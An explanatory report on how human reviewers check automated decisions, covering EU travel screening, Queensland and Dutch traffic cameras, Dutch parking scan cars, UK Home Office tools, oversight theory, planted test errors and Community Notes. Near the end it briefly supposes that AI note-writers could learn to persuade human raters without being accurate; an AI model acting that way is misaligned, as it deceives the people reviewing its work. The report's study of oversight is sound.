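The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) applies similar screening to visitors who don't need a visa, such as Americans and Britons. They must apply online before they travel. Software checks each application against EU and Interpol databases, a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or serious crime, and screening rules. The rules use combinations of characteristics such as age range, nationality, place of residence and occupation.

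If the system finds no match, it grants the authorisation without anyone looking at the application. If it finds one, staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, have up to 12 hours to check whether the match concerns the applicant. They discard false matches. If the match is correct or they are unsure, they send the application to a national office for manual processing.

Officials there must refuse some applicants, such as those a member state has formally barred from entry. In other cases they assess the risk themselves, and they must not refuse anyone automatically because of a screening rule. They normally have 96 hours from the application to decide, or longer if they ask for documents or an interview. Applicants can appeal against a refusal.

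The software can therefore approve a traveller by itself but can't refuse one. This makes sense if a wrongful refusal is the main worry, and it saves officials from reading millions of unremarkable applications. But officials will never see an application from a dangerous person who isn't in any database and doesn't match any screening rule.

In 2025 the EU scheduled the launch of ETIAS for the last quarter of 2026, followed by at least six months in which visitors could still enter without an authorisation. Even if it launched on schedule, the system would have been running for only about two months by early December 2026, too short a time to judge how well its reviewers work.

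### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

Road cameras provide the clearest figures on human review. In Queensland, Australia, cameras photograph passing drivers, and an AI system checks the photos for phones and missing seat belts. A private company owns and runs the system under a contract with the state's transport department. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the human review figures for 2024.

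| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The AI assesses a photograph | 208.4 million | |
| The company's staff check a possible offence | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Two people at the state revenue office check it again | 137,000 | 5% |
| The revenue office issues a fine | 114,000 | 83% |

The first two rows count assessments rather than cars, because the AI can assess the same photograph for both a phone and a seat belt.

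The AI filter makes human review practical. If each check takes ten seconds, checking all 208.4 million assessments would occupy more than 300 full-time reviewers for a year, compared with about four for the 2.7 million left after filtering.

The company's staff rejected about 95% of the images they saw. This high rate is partly deliberate, because sending staff more images lets them check more of the AI's work while its accuracy improves. The drawback is that staff see inside many cars whose drivers have done nothing wrong, although software first crops the images to hide irrelevant details and protect people's identities.

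These reviewers seem to have been very good at catching false alarms. If the revenue office's decisions were all correct, the company's staff let through about 23,000 of nearly 2.6 million wrong flags, or less than 1%. By comparison, the Sydney passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone else. But spotting a phone is much easier than matching a stranger's face, and the figures don't show how many real offences the staff rejected.

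The second check was also useful. The two reviewers at the revenue office rejected about one in six of the 137,000 cases that reached them, even though someone had already approved each one. Some of the rejected cases may have failed for other reasons, such as an unreadable number plate. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew, and drivers can contest a fine in court.

Institutional oversight was weaker than these individual checks. The transport department audits the AI's results against human assessments every week, but it had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy has required since September 2024. It had looked at privacy and some aspects of discrimination before the policy existed.

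### Fined for scratching his head

Dutch police have a similar system called MONOcam, which they usually set up on a bridge over a motorway. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the software finds each car's windscreen and looks on the driver's side for a hand holding a device. An officer then checks every possible offence. A second officer must normally agree before the police send the case to the agency that collects fines.

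In October 2023, Tim Hanssen drove past one of these cameras on the A2 motorway while, he says, scratching his head. The following month he received a fine of €380 plus €9 in costs, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 860*.

Hanssen, who works on image-analysis software, wrote a blog post quoted in Boing Boing's *man fined for scratching his head* (2024). He suggested that the police had trained their model on many pictures of drivers holding a phone to their ear but few of drivers with an empty hand there, so the model might have learned to detect the hand rather than the phone. This is plausible, but he was guessing about the police's data.

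Before Hanssen was fined, a person confirmed the software's mistaken finding that he was holding a phone. If the police followed their normal procedure, two people did. A hand beside an ear can look much the same whether or not it hides a phone, so the picture that the software misclassified could easily have misled two officers as well. Hanssen contested the fine and was told he might wait up to 26 weeks for an answer.

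In July 2025, a traffic camera mistook another driver's ice pack for a phone, according to PetaPixel's *Dutch Woman Fined $500 After Traffic Camera Mistakes Ice Pack for Phone* (2025). The woman was holding the ice pack to her face after having a wisdom tooth removed. The fine was addressed to her boyfriend because she had borrowed his car.

These cases show that human review can fail, but not how often. *Overtredingen 2025* (2026), the annual figures from the collection agency CJIB, lists 248,020 Dutch fines for holding a phone in 2025, up from 165,408 the year before. If one in 1,000 of those fines were wrong, about 250 people would have been wrongly fined, as Hanssen was. The number of automated fines is also growing. New fixed cameras produced 79,014 of the 134,752 phone fines in the first four months of 2026, according to Security Management's *meer verkeersovertredingen geconstateerd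 voor gevaarlijk rijgedrag* (2026).

### "When in doubt, throw it out"

For the study *Values? Camera? Action!* (2024), a researcher watched Dutch officers use MONOcam for more than 120 hours in 2021 and 2022. Almost all of them repeated a version of the rule "when in doubt, throw it out". In one case, an experienced officer thought a driver's posture and gaze were enough to prove an offence. His newer colleague could barely see the driver's hand and disagreed, so they deleted the picture.

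The officers clearly judged the software's suggestions for themselves, but they did not all doubt the same things. Some were very strict, while others approved pictures in which the "phone" could have been a pen. A manual specified how much of the fingers should be visible but left a lot to their judgement. Only one officer in each team had received formal training, and that officer was supposed to teach the rest.

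The officers were less careful about number plates, which the software nearly always read correctly. One officer said he usually checked them all at the end of a session, then realised that he hadn't. "That really makes you lazy," he said. This fits the experiments in which people became worse at spotting mistakes as mistakes became rarer. In Queensland, by contrast, the company's staff reject 19 out of 20 flags, so they have good reason to keep looking for errors.

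The police changed the system and gave officers more instruction in response to the study.

### Why parking fines go wrong more often

Reviewers who check road-camera pictures for phone use and missing seat belts have advantages over an officer in the street. They can zoom in or ask a colleague without keeping someone waiting on the pavement or losing them in a crowd. Their question is narrow, and they can often answer it from the picture. They also don't have to deal with a frightened or angry person, whose reaction might look suspicious.

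Dutch parking enforcement suggests that the picture reviewers see matters more than whether they avoid a confrontation. At least 40 Dutch councils use camera cars to read the plates of parked vehicles and check whether someone has paid. A person reviews every possible violation, but *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), a study by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, estimates that more than 10% of the resulting fines are wrong.

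The authority based this estimate on the roughly 10% of fines that councils cancel after an objection, and assumed that some people who were wrongly fined never object. It used data from only a few councils, and some of those councils may have cancelled fines for reasons other than error. It also could not say whether officers on foot make fewer mistakes. But if the estimate is roughly right, councils wrongly fine hundreds of thousands of drivers a year.

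The software usually reads number plates correctly, but a still picture taken from a passing car may not show that the driver was unloading a van or had displayed a disabled parking permit. An officer on foot can walk around the vehicle to check, whereas a reviewer in an office sees only the picture and may not realise that anything is missing.

Reviewers may also work too fast, even though their employers set no time limit. The authority cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that they judge dozens of pictures a minute, which at 30 a minute would leave two seconds for each picture.

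Some councils send an officer to the car when the reviewer is unsure, and a few always do. This costs more, but it gives the officer new information instead of another look at the same photograph. It could also keep a mistake from being repeated. Drivers learn of these fines by post, often days later, so someone whose permit the camera keeps missing can get several fines before the first letter arrives.

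### What the reviewers never see

Humans don't review the vast majority of what these systems process. In Queensland, the AI dismissed about 205.7 million assessments in 2024 without sending them to the company's reviewers. Most presumably involved drivers obeying the law, but some may have involved phone use that the AI missed.

The cameras may also miss more offences by some drivers than by others. The MONOcam study found that rain and poor light caused problems, and that coated windscreens, which are common on expensive cars, often produced coloured glare that hid the driver. The owner of a new, expensive car might therefore avoid a €380 fine that the owner of an older, cheaper car would get for the same offence. Checking the fines would not reveal this unfairness, because each one could be correct.

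Reviewers can also use the pictures for other purposes. One MONOcam officer saw a driver raising both middle fingers at the camera. Before rejecting the picture as evidence of phone use, he looked up the number plate, found that the car had no insurance and started a fine for that. He had singled out the car because its driver was rude, though it may well have been uninsured.

Unfair criteria are harder to catch than wrong matches. Suppose a passenger information unit flags people who pay cash for tickets on a particular route, and most of them are migrant workers visiting their families. A reviewer who only checks whether each passenger fits the rule will keep confirming matches. Parking enforcement carries a similar risk. Some Dutch councils send camera cars more often to areas where they have issued many fines, and the data protection authority warns that this could lead to indirect discrimination.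 Suppliers reply that their software also guarantees a minimum number of checks in every district. A reviewer in an office can't tell who is right, because each picture shows only a car whose driver hasn't paid.

The European court requires reviewers to look for discrimination and officials to reconsider regularly whether each criterion is still necessary. It also gives data protection officers and national regulators access to the criteria. These officers and regulators are better placed than a reviewer to notice a pattern, since they can compare the passengers a rule flags with everyone else on the same flights.

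## What makes a human check effective

Queensland's reviewers seem to catch nearly all of the false alarms from road cameras, while Dutch councils keep issuing wrong parking fines that a person has approved. Both groups judge photographs on a screen, which usually show whether a driver is holding a phone but may not show whether someone is unloading a parked van. How many mistakes reviewers catch therefore depends partly on how an organisation sets up the check, which it can change.

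### Where a check can fail

Gaube, Langer and colleagues write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that catching a system's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the reviewer can detect them, and whether the available intervention works. In the Dutch parking checks, the errors often aren't detectable. The Sydney passport officers could see both faces but often couldn't tell strangers apart. In London's early facial recognition trials, operators sometimes rejected a match after a colleague had already gone to stop the person.

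These losses compound. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes, and 70 of them are visible in the material the reviewer gets. If she notices 60% of the visible mistakes and acts in time on 80% of those, she corrects about 34. Training her to notice 90% would raise the total to about 50, but even if she noticed every visible mistake, she would correct only 56.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look more closely at the reviewer, who must meet four conditions:

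- causal power, meaning that her actions can really change the outcome;
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation and her options;
- self-control, which she loses if she is exhausted or the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander;
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent the harm.

The condition about intentions explains why more training would not have helped in Moscow, where the officers worked for the people abusing the system.

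### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a more demanding standard, mainly for autonomous weapons. They argue that a person can be in the loop without being in control, for example if her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They set two conditions for meaningful control.

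The first is tracking, which means the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would act differently if those reasons or the facts were different. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background, so it gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. Meta's nudity filter failed in a similar way when it removed a post about breast cancer symptoms, because it responded to the bare skin and not to the reason Meta's rules allowed the picture.

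The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to both understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects. If the engineers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition. Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit came close to this. The state police warned that the match was only a lead, but a city detective treated it as much more than that.

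This account leaves room for institutional oversight. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, since the relevant reasons can be those of designers or lawmakers. A system under meaningful control can still serve a bad purpose, as the Moscow cameras arguably did.

Later work distinguishes immediate reasons from distant ones. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a system can follow the immediate reasons perfectly and still fail the distant ones. For example, a camera that flags everyone on a watchlist does what the operator asked, but if a court has already dealt with one of those people, stopping him does not serve the list's purpose.

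The theory is more useful for diagnosing failures than for running a review team, because it does not specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them.

### Time for each case

A reviewer can quickly confirm that a picture shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. This example comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data.

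In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. The researchers did not measure which approach caught more errors.

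If reviewers spend more time on each case, they can review fewer cases, so the organisation must hire more people, flag fewer cases or let the machine decide more of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends the last option when reviewers have less time than a competent person needs. The system would act within fixed limits, and people would audit samples of its work. The paper predicts that this catches more errors than having people hurriedly approve everything, but it reports no experiment.

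Reviewers may also spread their attention unevenly. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who carefully assesses the successful candidate but rejects another with a click because of a low score. Moderators could give similarly little attention to users whose posts score badly, even though those users have the most to lose.

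### Information the machine didn't have

Having a person review the same image the software used helps only if that person is better at reading it than the software. New information can help even if the reviewer is no better at reading the image, so it makes sense for Dutch councils to send an officer to the parked car.

The Home Office's plans for using live facial recognition in immigration enforcement include a similar step. Staff must carry out secondary identity checks before they act on an alert, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office publishes LFR privacy assessment for immigration enforcement*. How much this protects people depends on which records staff use for the check. If they confirm a woman's name and then consult the same outdated record that put her on the watchlist, they will repeat the mistake.

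Presenting the same information more clearly may not make human checks much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested displays that help people check the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. The new design helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

### Permission to refuse

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. The rules allowed advisers to change the result. But the EDPS reports that advisers had too much work and little guidance on when to make changes, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, reported in 2019 that staff had questioned fewer than one in 100 of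 the algorithm's decisions.

Targets can have the same effect without any prohibition. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, management rewarded staff for the number of debt notices they processed, and many of them sent notices without properly reviewing them.

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks for reviewers to be able to override decisions and, if they suspect a general fault, halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. One nervous reviewer could then stop a system that works well, so somebody senior has to be available to decide quickly whether to restart it.

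### The Home Office's immigration tool

Staff who are free to disagree with a tool may still avoid doing so if disagreeing takes more work. Privacy International makes this complaint about Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a Home Office tool that applies written rules to suggest which immigration case an official should deal with next, and how.

Privacy International obtained some of the training material after a year of information requests. Its report *Automating the hostile environment* says that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. If each explanation takes four minutes, an official who rejects ten recommendations a day spends 40 minutes explaining them. The report also says that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Lawyers for some of the people affected say that officials sometimes accept recommendations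 without recording any reason.

The Home Office disputes that officials rubber-stamp recommendations. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), it says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. Staff must also enter an accepted action into a separate casework system before it takes effect, so accepting a recommendation takes some extra effort. The ICO accepted that IPIC does not make automated decisions, but it was ruling on which documents the Home Office could withhold and did not test how carefully officials review the recommendations.

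The two sides also disagree about how much the tool influences. The Home Office says the tool only suggests which cases to prioritise. In August 2025, Privacy International complained to the regulator that the tool's recommendations inform decisions about detention and removal (*PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*). The complaint also covers a second tool, used to review whether migrants should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Privacy International says reviewers can only accept or reject this second tool's recommendation, which is typically to continue the tag or switch to a device that isn't attached to the body.

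Explanations of rejections help engineers find faults in the rules. The Home Office could keep that benefit and remove the imbalance by asking for a short reason for acceptances as well as rejections. Officials would then spend longer on easy cases, and some would paste in the same sentence every time. Asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances and rejections would take less time.

### Judging first and judging twice

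Seeing the machine's answer can bias reviewers towards it, as face-matching experiments found. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that measures of this kind, which make people think before accepting an AI's advice, reduced overreliance on it. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

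Having reviewers judge each case before they see the software's answer takes more time, because they must work through even the easy cases alone. It also works badly for alerts, since an officer who receives one already knows that the software found a match. The police could hide this by mixing in pairs of faces that the software had rejected. A first judgement also does little good if reviewers abandon it when the software's answer differs, so it's safer to send those cases to a third person.

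A second reviewer can also catch wrong alerts that the first one missed. If each reviewer misses 40% of wrong alerts and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. But reviewers tend to find the same cases hard. If the second reviewer misses 70% of the wrong alerts the first one missed, 28% get through. Adding a second reviewer roughly doubles the work, and if either can reject an alert, the police will lose more correct ones. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct alerts, the police could lose up to about 10% of them.

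The two readers must not see each other's answers, or each may rely on the other, as the police did when they stopped Denise Green's car without comparing its plate with the stolen one. Gaube and colleagues noticed a similar risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers. Somebody also has to settle disagreements between the readers.

### What a low override rate means

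Organisations often measure human review by the override rate, the share of a machine's outputs that reviewers reject or change. A low rate can mean either that the machine is nearly always right or that reviewers have stopped checking its outputs.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises early advice from British regulators that organisations should identify reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they really assessed its outputs. These reviewers' decisions may legally count as solely automated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. That judgement is fair over thousands of cases but not over a few dozen, because if 1% of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer has a 60% chance of seeing no errors in her first 50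 cases.

A supervisor can tell the two explanations apart by secretly adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. The table compares two invented teams, each with 1,000 real alerts and 50 planted wrong ones.

| | Careful team, good machine | Careless team, poor machine |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts that are wrong | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong alerts rejected | 8 | 10 |
| Right alerts rejected | 2 | 0 |
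| Override rate on real alerts | 1% | 1% |
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Wrong alerts let through | 2 | 90 |

The supervisor can't see the first row, but can estimate it. The careless team caught 10% of the planted errors, so it probably caught about 10% of the genuine ones too. It found ten genuine errors, which suggests a total of about 100. With only 50 planted cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 300, but the supervisor would still know that something was badly wrong.

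Planted errors give a reliable estimate of how many real ones reviewers catch only if they are equally hard to spot. A crude fake, such as a match between a man of 20 and a man of 70, would make the team look better than it is. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes, so somebody must keep making new ones.

For years, airports have used software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real luggage and then notifies the screener that the object was a test. The tests keep screeners in practice at finding objects they would otherwise rarely see.

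The EDPS checklist allows planted test cases only when they don't harm reviewers' work or affect individuals. In live facial recognition, the police would have to withdraw a fake alert before anyone approached a member of the public. On social media, planted cases can expose moderators to more violent images, so a platform should use the mildest suitable examples.

Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting good outputs. A high override rate isn't a sign of success either. The EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent correction isn't fit to use.

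### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

Re-examining a random sample of finished decisions, including decisions that nobody appealed, tests the whole process, whereas planted errors test only the reviewer. If the two invented platforms with the same 31% overturn rate each re-examined 1,000 randomly chosen removals, the better one would find about 40 mistakes and the worse one about 200. At five minutes a post, one person could check each sample in about two weeks.

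The EDPS suggests sampling, for example, 10% of decisions. But the precision of the result depends mainly on the number of cases sampled, not their share of the total. Ten percent of the posts and comments Facebook removed in the EU in half a year would be nearly 2.4 million, far more than it would need to estimate an overall error rate. A platform would do better to sample 1,000 decisions from each language.

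In a small organisation, auditing a fixed percentage of cases can mean checking too few to find errors. The 1% audit of retrospective facial recognition searches covers only about 70 searches a year at an average British police force. If officers mishandled 1% of searches, about half of these forces would find no mishandled searches in a year's audit.

Samples should also include cases where the machine did nothing, although checking these takes much more work. In the earlier example of 100 million harmless posts, the low threshold left only about one violation among every 20,000 unflagged posts. Auditors would find more by concentrating on posts that scored just below the threshold, but they would then miss violations that the classifier scored as completely harmless.

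### Sending corrections back to the source

If a reviewer corrects only the case at hand, the same mistake may recur. This happened at the British border after the Home Office replaced its watchlist system with Helios on 2 October 2024. A dedicated team had previously corrected wrong records in real time, but in Helios only the owner of the original data could change them.

ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* explains that staff had no dedicated way to report errors. The Home Office also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer act on them.

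The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026, staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and around 5,000 incorrect records had been removed. Border officers could evidently recognise many of the errors, but before the system was introduced they had no reliable way to stop them recurring. The regulator found that incorrect records had led to people being detained for extra checks.

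A reporting system needs staff to investigate each report, since letting any officer delete a watchlist entry would create a different risk. It also needs a deadline for each investigation, because a traveller may come back through the same airport the following week.

### Who should do the reviewing?

Employees are usually best able to fix a fault because they can see the company's records and talk to its engineers, but they depend on the company for their jobs. Contractors cost less and can cover more languages, but they often work under worse conditions and may have no access to the people who write the rules or train the classifier. Outside appeal bodies are more independent, though they are slower and see few cases.

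In 2020, Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang proposed "digital juries", in which a small group of users votes on a disputed post, with or without discussing it first. Jurors have no commercial interest in the outcome and may understand a joke that a contractor abroad would miss. But a jury takes several people's time for every case, and a majority may be unfair to an unpopular minority. Juries would also be unsuitable for private messages or images of child abuse.

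Community Notes, on X, opens review to a much larger group. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A simple majority isn't enough, because one political side could then outvote the other. In the version that Twitter's researchers published in 2022, the software explains each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

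The software infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings. If only people on one side like a note, the software attributes their approval to their shared viewpoint, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If people who usually disagree with each other like the note, its score rises, and the note appears publicly once the score passes a threshold.

In July 2025, X began a trial that let AI systems, as well as people, write Community Notes. People still rate the notes, and a note appears only after enough raters with different views approve it. This is a stronger check than one hurried reviewer, but AI could produce far more notes than volunteers have time to rate. It could also learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate.

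The method is also slow, and the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never reached the public. A note only adds information to a post. Nobody has shown that the same method could decide whether to close an account, a decision that often depends on private evidence.

### Which reviewers users accept

Christina Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and randomly attributed them to contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although earlier work had suggested that juries would seem most legitimate.

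Fan and Zhang had earlier found more support for juries. People who served on their juries thought the process fairer than platforms' usual methods, though they disagreed about whether a jury's decision should be binding. Taking part may have made them more favorable, whereas Pan's participants only read a description. Most users of a large platform would also not serve on a jury, so Pan's result is probably a better guide to how they would react.

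Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,810 Americans and found that people on both the left and the right trusted Community Notes more than plain warnings that a post was misleading. This seemed to be mainly because the notes explained what was wrong, rather than because ordinary users had written them. A platform could therefore gain some of that trust by giving better explanations, whoever reviews the post.

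Participants in Pan's experiment judged a decision's legitimacy more by whether they agreed with it than by who had made it. Even a panel of experts will struggle to convince someone that it was right to delete their post.
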